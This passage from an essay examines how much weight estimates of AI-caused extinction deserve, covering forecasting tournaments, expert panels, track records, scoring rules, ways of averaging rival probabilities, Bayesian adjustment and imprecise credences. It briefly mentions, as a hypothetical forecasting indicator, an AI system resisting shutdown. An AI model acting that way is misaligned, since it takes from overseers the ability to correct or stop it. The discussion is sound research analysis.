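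The 5% is low largely because of arithmetic, so it doesn't show that evidence hardly matters to these people. As in the cyberattack example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think they are more than 10% likely to later raise that to 1%. The sceptics thought the first event very unlikely, but said it would make them ten times more worried. Both groups did fairly well on the test of whether someone can name in advance an observation that would change their estimate. The researchers also didn't ask about several of the events occurring together, which might close much more of the gap.

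The two groups could also interpret the same event differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI system that resists being shut down. A concerned participant might picture a system that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture one that meets the question's wording on a technicality. They would then be right to react differently.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts and superforecasters have nearly converged on how far and how fast AI will develop. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals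 at almost all non-physical work. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Participants also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved.

Superforecasters are now more worried than experts about some dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely it is that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a probability of 70% and the median expert 62%.

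No similar evidence shows that the gap on extinction has closed. The institute's summary gives experts' median probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 (2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly), but no medians for superforecasters. Agreement about AI's abilities also needn't lead to agreement about extinction. In 2023 the sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same probability, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100, but their probabilities that it would cause an existential catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold.

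Individual experts are often unsure of their own answers too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. A single number for the risk of extinction may therefore leave out about as much uncertainty as there is disagreement between experts.

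### Different outcomes and different dates

Some of the gap exists because people are answering different questions. The 2023 project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world ruled forever by AI in which millions of people lived comfortably wouldn't count, although it might under Bostrom's definition. One reader of the institute's summary thought extinction was about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, so two people with that same view could report figures about five times apart, depending on which outcome they were estimating.

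When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32, so part of the original gap came from disagreement about whether anyone would survive.

The time horizon makes a larger difference. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The two groups disagreed mainly about when the danger would come. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

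The longer period alone can't explain the gap, though. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, nearly twenty times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. They must also have expected the danger to come late, or thought that most of the disasters would fall short of extinction or permanent collapse. The question changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

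Differences in definition don't show that the estimates are arbitrary, since people who answer different questions should give different answers. The disagreement about dates is real, but evidence about the speed of AI progress bears on it, and the recent panels suggest that forecasters respond to that evidence.

### Small differences that multiply

Several ordinary disagreements can combine to produce an enormous gap. Suppose two people break an AI catastrophe into six steps, as Carlsmith did. One gives each step a probability of 76%, given the steps before it, and the other gives each step 33%. Most people would call this a normal difference of opinion on any single step. But the six probabilities multiply to 19% for the first person and 0.13% for the second, which is almost exactly the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics.

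The participants often leaned one way or the other because of the reference class they chose. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and that many unlikely things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group started from the observation that when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents, they drove large mammals to extinction. Both observations are correct. The groups disagreed about which past cases most resemble the arrival of very capable AI, and there is no agreed method for settling that.

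They also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics thought such arguments had a poor record and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This explains why the test for self-copying AI would have changed the sceptics' estimates much more than those of the concerned participants, who had already accepted the theory and would have changed theirs very little.

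Some of the difference probably has little to do with AI. In the tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. By median estimate, experts and superforecasters both considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, though they differed seven- or eightfold on the probability of each. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. Evidence can bear on that view, such as how societies have recovered from past disasters, but the view may also come from temperament. To the extent that it does, the person's estimate is arbitrary, even if their arguments for it are good.

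Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that estimates differ because people who don't expect to find out whether they were right look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The tournament participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation, but it would also fit if the worried participants were right about a danger that grows exponentially. Karger points out that the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who disagree completely about 2100 can agree about next year. The tournament's results so far don't settle which explanation is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found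 that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Who takes part

Group medians also depend on whom the organisers recruit and who stays. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community in which concern about existential risk is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggests, though nobody has tested it, that the experts who agreed to spend months on such an odd project were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone.

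In the 2023 project, the organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence of how much experts or forecasters in general disagree. Even so, the highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2%, just below the lowest among the concerned, 2.4%. The median of all 22 answers would be 2.2%, but only because the organisers invited equal numbers from each side. With a few more sceptics, it would have been lower. The sceptics' own estimates also differed by a much larger factor than the two groups' medians did, ranging from 0.0001% (one in a million) to 2%.

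A change in recruitment may also partly explain why experts' figures look lower in 2026. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. The 2026 panel gave 10%, even assuming rapid progress. Experts may have become less worried in those four years, or the institute may have asked different experts.

Selection makes it arbitrary to treat one group's median as "the expert estimate", but it doesn't make each member's estimate arbitrary. Someone may have become a safety researcher because the evidence persuaded them that AI is dangerous, just as someone who found the arguments weak would have chosen another career. But an outsider can't tell whether a group formed this way or consists of like-minded people who persuaded one another.

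### How the question is asked

The most worrying result comes from a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament. Several hundred college graduates first answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The researchers then went back to the same people with ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a death from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The second figure is 600,000 times lower than the 2% they had given before.

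The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A follow-up suggests it was the examples. When the researchers removed the least likely ones, several people chose the lowest number remaining. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of. Percentages can instead make estimates too high, because people seldom use them for anything rarer than 1%. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to give an optimistic answer about AI causing extinction and suggested about 15%.

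Most of these respondents seem to have chosen a number almost arbitrarily, but that doesn't make both answers equally reasonable. The lifespans of other mammal species suggest a natural extinction risk of about one in a million a year, or roughly 1 in 13,000 by 2100. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for all causes together is more than a thousand times lower. Humans are harder to wipe out than most mammals, but so large a difference needs a good argument, and the list that includes lightning and presidents doesn't contain one.

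When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by a factor of 1,000, it would be about 1 in 260,000.

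Probability estimates can be informative even when they depend on the response format. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared asking people to write down a probability with asking them to mark it on a visual scale. People who used the scale gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. But with every format, the answers were correlated with people's health behaviour and outcomes. However, people have some experience of their own health, unlike extinction.

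### Does disagreement make an estimate arbitrary?

In the late nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the rate at which rock cools to calculate that the Earth was probably 20 to 40 million years old. Many geologists thought it had to be far older because sediment builds up so slowly. Both sides had evidence but disagreed about which kind to trust. The Earth turned out to be about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times Kelvin's figure. His estimate was badly wrong but not arbitrary, because he derived it from measurements and physicists could find the mistaken assumption behind it.

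Disagreement about extinction could be of this kind. If one person says 20% and another says 0.12%, at least one of them must be badly misjudging the evidence or lack evidence that the other has, which is a reason for both to be less confident. A critic who calls a number arbitrary also has to show that nothing supports it over a very different one. The public survey comes close to showing this, because the same people gave two very different answers within one study and learned nothing about extinction in between. The gap between the sceptics and the concerned group is weaker evidence of arbitrariness, because the two groups could say what they disagreed about and what would change their minds.

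Agreement can be just as misleading. The public's first answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, both for AI and for extinction in general, but most of this agreement vanished when the researchers changed the question. Someone who saw only the first answers might have thought that three very different groups had independently arrived at similar numbers.

People may also agree because they copy one another. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' median would be 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their minds about the risk, and 0.02% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would assume their peers had learned something new. That is a reasonable assumption, but if everyone in a group relies on the others in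 this way, a hundred matching estimates may provide no more evidence than one.

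## Whose estimate should be trusted, and how can rival estimates be combined?

A record of accurate forecasts would be better evidence than agreement. Nobody can have such a record for human extinction, but the people who forecast it have also forecast many other events, and we now know how some of those turned out.

### Track records so far

The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, green energy, carbon capture and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that if anyone's estimates of AI risk deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because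 domain experts had forecast worse in earlier research. The tournament's results so far don't support preferring the superforecasters.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
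| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

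Each of the four AI results was only two to four times more probable on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters'. All four depend on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. If they were independent, together they would be about 65 times more probable on the experts' figures, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI. The results also concern AI's abilities, which the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 disagreed about far less than they did about the danger.

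The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy may be the wrong thing to reward anyway. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that then didn't happen. The same rule would be right about extinction every time anyone could check it, even if the risk were high.

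Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

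This is a good reason to distrust a low estimate of extinction risk if it depends on AI progressing slowly. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a low estimate from someone who expects rapid progress but thinks people will keep control of the results. Company leaders may have forecast best because they knew what they were about to release, and they can't tell from that whether much more powerful systems will be safe.

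### Can scores expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record couldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other, more cautious forecaster does the same, except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The cautious forecaster is therefore wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point.

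Forecasters usually compare their records using one of two scores. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the exact forecaster's average advantage is of the order of ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score, where ε is the cautious forecaster's minimum, here 0.01. But luck makes a forecaster's score on each question vary, with a variance of about 0.1, so it moves the average over *N* questions by about √(0.1/*N*). For the advantage to stand out, *N* has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million questions) on the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) on the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration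 is "empirically undetectable".

However, they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the luck then comes from questions on which both would have given the same forecast. One forecaster might get many events with probabilities near 50%, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly, while the other gets many near-certainties. If both answer the same questions, as they would in a tournament, their scores are identical on 99% of them and that luck cancels out.

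The calculation for shared questions, using the logarithmic score, goes roughly as follows. Take an event whose true probability *p* is below ε. If it doesn't happen, the exact forecaster gains about ε − *p* on the cautious one. If it does happen, the exact forecaster loses ln(ε/*p*). Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected gain of about

ε − p − p ln(ε/p)

Averaged over all questions, including the 99% where there is no difference, this comes to ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance of the difference is also about ε²/4, so its standard deviation is ε/2, or 0.005. For the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead after *N* questions, the expected lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation:

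N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2

N = 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

That is about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, both the expected gain and the variance rise to ε/4 per question, and *N* falls to 10.8/ε, or about 1,080. The same calculation with the Brier score gives about 80,000 and 800. These figures are approximate, partly because only about five of the rare events would happen in either case, but it is feasible to ask this many questions. A few large tournaments could ask a thousand about unlikely events.

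Even so, such a test probably wouldn't tell us whom to believe about extinction. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, and their ordinary mistakes would bring back much of the luck that is removed by asking everyone the same questions. The test also becomes harder as the risks get smaller. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in 10,000 would take about 108,000 questions, all about events less likely than that.

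A disagreement as large as 20% against 0.12%, though, could be tested with only a few questions. Suppose there were 14 comparable, independent dangers, and the concerned group gave each a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe while the sceptics gave each 0.12%. If none ended in catastrophe, that result would be about 22 times more probable on the sceptics' figures than on the concerned group's. But nobody has a list of 14 comparable dangers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reference classes applies to forecasters as well as forecasts. Someone who is very good at judging the chance of a bank failure or a coup may still have no special skill at judging whether AI will kill everyone.

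### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

Someone who can't tell which group to believe might average their estimates. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10.1%. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is 57.7, and odds of 1 to 57.7 are a probability of 1.7%. The choice of average therefore changes the answer by a factor of about six.

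The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one group has the correct probability and each group is equally likely to be the one that does. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two urns you draw a ball from. Half the balls are red in the first urn, and 1 in 1,000 are red in the second. The chance of drawing a red ball is then just over 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3%, and anyone who took bets at that price would lose a lot of money. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar case where one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener has no idea which to trust. The two methods give 5.5% and 3.2% here, so the choice between them matters less than it does when estimates are further apart.

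The arithmetic mean makes it hard to reach a low estimate. Someone who gives the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right, and the sceptics 90%, still gets 2.1%. To get below 0.2%, they would have to give the concerned group less than a 0.5% chance. The worry is that any group can raise the average by naming a high enough figure, however weak its reasons. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.12% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, even though they might have learned something important.

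The geometric mean makes more sense if each group has some evidence that the other lacks, or if both are making noisy guesses at the same quantity. Conveniently, it also gives the same result whether we average before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose both groups learn something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each group's odds double, and so does the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean, however, is 18.3% if we average first and 16.8% if the groups update first. This difference is a drawback only if the groups' weights stay fixed. The concerned group had thought the evidence more likely, so someone deciding which group to believe should now give that group slightly more weight, which raises the 16.8% to 18.3%.

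The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, since one very confident sceptic can greatly lower it. If the sceptics' figure were one in a million, the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. If anybody answered exactly zero, as some of the AI researchers in the large survey did, it would be zero, whatever the other respondents answered.

On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, the geometric method had a slightly better Brier score than the arithmetic one, 0.116 against 0.122 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the type of average. But the forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, where the two methods seldom differ much, so this comparison is not much help in deciding how to average 20% with 0.12%.

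The choice of forecasters can also matter more than the method of averaging their forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest between AI forecasting systems and ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, almost a tie, while a team of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points behind. The organisers can find out which forecasters to leave out when questions resolve, but they can't do this for extinction. Leaving out the people with the strangest answers would mean deciding in advance which answers are strange.

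Averaging forecasts generally helps. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters of AI risk may all share the same bias. With a hundred forecasters whose errors are independent, the typical error of the average is a tenth of one person's. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, such as having read the same books, the average's typical error is 71% of one person's, and adding a thousand more forecasters would barely reduce it.

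### A simulation of low-risk worlds

The choice of average also determines the result of a well-known attempt to lower estimates of AI risk. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, asked 42 people interested in the subject for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. The questions set no deadline for the catastrophe and assumed that somebody would build human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

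Bates, whose background is in health economics, thinks this figure hides how much people disagree about each step. Bates picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied those answers instead of the averages, then repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The geometric mean was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original estimate.

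The results lean towards low risk because a low probability at any one step makes the product small, and high probabilities at other steps can't offset it. If four steps have a probability of 60% each and a fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%, and adding a sixth step with a probability of 100% doesn't raise it. Bates repeated the exercise with the answers of self-described experts, and again with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and Carlsmith's reviewers. In both cases, 35–40% of the results were below 3%.

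The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. Bates borrows an illustration of their argument in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but there is an even chance of none, so the average can mislead someone who wants to know whether an empty sky is puzzling. But a funder who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is needs the average over the possible worlds, as in the urn example.

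Critics made this objection soon after the essay appeared, and pointed out that the ordinary mean of the simulated risks was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. (The 18.7% should have matched this mean if it came from ordinary averages and the random picks were independent, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.) Bates accepts that people can dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, but considers the distribution more important than any single number. The distribution does suggest that it would be useful to find out whether we live in one of the low-risk worlds. Bates thinks the best way to do this is to investigate whether people could contain an AI system that had started to misbehave.

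Picking each step's answer from a different person can also lower the average estimate. Suppose one person gives all six steps 90% and another gives them all 30%. Their overall estimates are 53% and 0.07%, which average 26.6%. If we instead pick each step's answer at random from either person, the average result is only 4.7%, because most of the mixtures combine one person's optimism with the other's pessimism, a view that neither of them holds. Bates's respondents may have been similarly consistent in their outlooks. When Bates asked them for the overall risk directly, their average answer was 23.2%.

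### Treating an estimate as a noisy signal

There are few other estimates to average with Greaves and MacAskill's claim that $1 billion would lower existential risk by one in 100,000, but one can still compare it with what one would have expected before hearing it. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes how in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011).

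Karnofsky's example is a website that ranks beers by their reviews. A beer with three perfect reviews probably isn't better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars out of five. So the site adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, each with the site's average score, 3.66. The first beer then gets 3.97 and the second 4.70. The fewer real reviews a beer has, the closer its score stays to the average.

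An estimate of what a charity achieves has no number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the width of its margin of error instead. We start with a prior, the range of results we would expect from actions of this kind, and treat the estimate as a measurement that contains random error. If both have a normal distribution, the adjusted estimate is an average of the two, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation, σ):

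adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ σ²prior + estimate ÷ σ²estimate) ÷ (1 ÷ σ²prior + 1 ÷ σ²estimate)

For risk reduction, it makes sense to work with orders of magnitude, so that one in 100,000 becomes −5. Suppose we would have expected $1 billion to reduce existential risk by about one in 100 million, or −8, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Suppose also that the estimate of −5 has a standard deviation of two. The weights are then 1 and 0.25:

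(−8 × 1 + −5 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25 = −7.4

The adjusted figure is about one in 25 million, 250 times smaller than the original estimate. Suppose someone else is less sure what to expect and gives the prior a standard deviation of three, keeping everything else the same. The prior's weight falls to 0.11, and the adjusted figure is −5.9, or about one in 800,000. The two people agree about the estimate, how noisy it is and the most likely result of such spending, but their answers differ by a factor of thirty because one of them thinks exceptional results are less rare.

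The difference is even larger if they want the expected reduction. The figures above are medians, and Kaas (2013) points out in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* that on a logarithmic scale the mean is higher than the median, since a result ten times larger than expected adds more than a result ten times smaller takes away. With the narrow prior, the mean is about one in 3 million. With the wide prior, it is 0.18%, which is more than the entire 0.1% risk that Greaves and MacAskill think AI poses. Capping the possible reduction at 0.1% lowers this mean to about one in 13,000, which is still several times higher than the original estimate. Karnofsky intended the adjustment to restrain optimistic estimates, but it raises this one if the prior is wide enough.

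Another reason to adjust estimates downwards applies even when each estimate is unbiased. As *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. If four kinds of spending were equally effective, and each estimate had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the best-looking one would typically seem about a hundred times better than it was.

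### Where does the prior come from?

Karnofsky admits that it is hard to justify any particular prior. The beer site gives no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred, although its rankings seem to have changed dramatically when it altered the number. The site does have an average score for beers, but the prior for a charity that treats parasitic worms could be based on other deworming charities, health charities, or charitable spending in general, and nobody has good figures for any of these. Karnofsky therefore prefers to rely on informed intuition and to say so openly.

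David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, showed how much the assumed spread in cost-effectiveness matters, even for ordinary charities. He took an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100 and assumed it was among the best 5% of results. A typical charity working on the disease then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by four orders of magnitude, but for about $260 if they differ by only one.

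Karnofsky also applies the method to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over $10. A naive calculation favors paying, because even a tiny chance of preventing so much harm seems worth the money. Suppose the value of your actions has a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a claim to be worth *X* could easily be wrong by *X*. The adjusted value is then *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to only 0.001, so a more extravagant threat gives you less reason to pay.

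Kaas, whose essay was a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that works on AI risk, replies that this result depends on a prior that nearly rules out large effects. On a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the middle is about 10²² times less probable than one at the middle. Yet vaccinating people in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones, which a normal prior would have treated as almost impossible. Priors on a logarithmic scale are less extreme, and they weaken the case for reducing existential risk less. The narrow prior above lowers the expected effect of AI spending about thirtyfold, but on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the future, that effect would have to fall 4,000-fold before bednets did better. A lower central value for the prior could still close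 that gap, as could a smaller future like the one Thorstad describes.

A second objection is that whoever made the estimate may already have adjusted it. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, chose a cautious baseline risk. If we shrink their result towards a sceptical prior, we may count the same scepticism twice. To avoid this, we would need to know how much of their 1% share reflects evidence about AI safety work and how much reflects their own prior, and they may not know themselves.

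More evidence can reduce the prior's influence. With the narrow prior, four independent estimates of −5, each as noisy as the first, would move the adjusted figure from −7.4 to −6.5. Four estimates that relied on the same reasoning would leave it at −7.4. The effect of AI safety spending has hardly one estimate with independent support, so the adjusted figure depends mostly on the prior.

Some evidence also constrains the prior. The four kinds of spending that Greaves and MacAskill assessed differ in estimated effectiveness by a factor of more than three million, which fits a wide prior better than a narrow one. But some of that spread must come from errors in the estimates, and four examples are a poor sample. Toby Ord, who agreed with Karnofsky that estimates need adjusting, also pointed out that some health programmes do more harm than good. A logarithmic scale can't represent net harm,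 and one of the main disagreements about AI safety spending is how likely it is to do harm.

Kaas suggests a way for people to discover how strong their own prior is. They imagine a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that we can help to protect, and is otherwise an ordinary coin. They then ask how many heads in a row would convince them that there is such a future. Each head doubles the odds. Someone who would be convinced after ten heads can't have started with odds much below one in 1,000, while someone who started at one in 100 million would need about 27 heads just to reach even odds. Two people could answer honestly and consistently and still have starting odds that differ by a factor of 100,000.

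## Should deep uncertainty be stated as one number or as a range?

Someone who tries Kaas's coin test may have no idea whether it would take ten heads or thirty to convince them. If their starting odds are that unclear, any single probability they report may mislead people. Some philosophers think such a person should instead have an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a set of probabilities, such as everything from one in 10 million to one in 1,000. The alternative is to keep one number and say how resilient it is, meaning how little they expect it to change with more evidence or thought. A donor could then say that $1 billion lowers existential risk by one in 100,000, but that a month of study might well change the figure tenfold.

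Representing deep uncertainty as a range instead of a single number requires a different rule for making decisions, and the best-known such rule lets people reach far fewer conclusions.

### Why believe a range?

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see what could justify putting the probability that the next item will be toothpaste at 44% instead of 21% or 78%. Elga argues against imprecise credences, but his example shows why they appeal to people.

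*Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) also rejects ranges, but sets out their defenders' case. James Joyce considers a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Most people would put heads at 50%. But someone who reaches that figure by treating every bias as equally likely must also give a probability of exactly 17/101 to seeing fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses. That is slightly more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die, so they should prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on rolling a one. Joyce thinks they don't know enough to justify that preference. He thinks they should keep every probability compatible with their evidence, which here may mean everything from 0 to 100%. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson compare a needlessly precise credence to reading 4:03 on a digital clock and believing that it is 4:03 and 36 seconds.

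In a 2016 paper on the long-run effects of charity, Greaves applied the idea to malaria nets. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may speed up innovation or strain the environment. There are good arguments on each side and no agreed way of weighing them, so perhaps a rational person would have no single probability that the overall effect is good. Greaves was tentative about this, and allowed that the orthodox view, that people should simply settle on a number, might be right.

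### The unanimity rule

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, asks how someone with a set of probabilities should act. They can't simply pick the option with the highest expected value, because each probability in the set gives a different expected value. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, on which one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. If one option has the higher expected value on some probabilities and the other does on the rest, the person prefers neither, but they aren't indifferent either. An indifferent person would choose whichever option came with an extra dollar. This person may still have no preference, because a dollar may be too little to give that option the higher expected value on every probability.

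Mogensen uses the rule to compare malaria nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant the wish of a critically ill child. Nets can save a child's life for less than that. But if the future could be enormous, changing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would matter far more than either the wish or the life. Mogensen argues that nobody can exclude the possibility that nets raise the risk by that much. A reasonable set of probabilities would therefore include one that favors Make-A-Wish, and the rule would permit a donor to give to either charity. Mogensen also doubts that the rule would ever require anyone to fund work on extinction risk, because there is so little evidence that such work succeeds.

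Mogensen admits that there is no proof that the set must be this wide, and that the argument rests largely on intuition. Mogensen also doesn't claim that the maximality rule is correct, only that it is too plausible to rule out. The known alternatives have problems too. One judges every option by its lowest expected value in the set, but rationality surely doesn't require so much pessimism. Another permits an option only if it is best on at least one probability in the set. Suppose the set contains two probabilities and a donor must choose among three grants. Grant A saves ten lives on one probability and none on the other, grant B does the reverse, and grant C saves four on both. This rule forbids C because it is never best, although a cautious donor might reasonably choose it. The maximality rule permits C because neither A nor B beats it on both probabilities.

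### One number, and how fragile it is

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, objects that the maximality rule leaves two options unranked if even one probability in the set disagrees with the rest. This would make sense if people had no idea which probabilities in their set were more reasonable, but they usually have some idea. Someone who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70% will often find one of these more plausible. Lewis thinks they should combine such impressions into a best guess, however rough, and then say how fragile it is.

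Two people can give the same probability with very different resilience, meaning that new evidence would change one person's number much more than the other's. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another has Joyce's mystery coin and considers every bias equally likely. Both put heads at 50%. After three heads in a row, the first still says 50%, while the second should say 80%. Carr points out that their beliefs about the bias of their coins already capture this difference, so the second person doesn't also need a range for heads.

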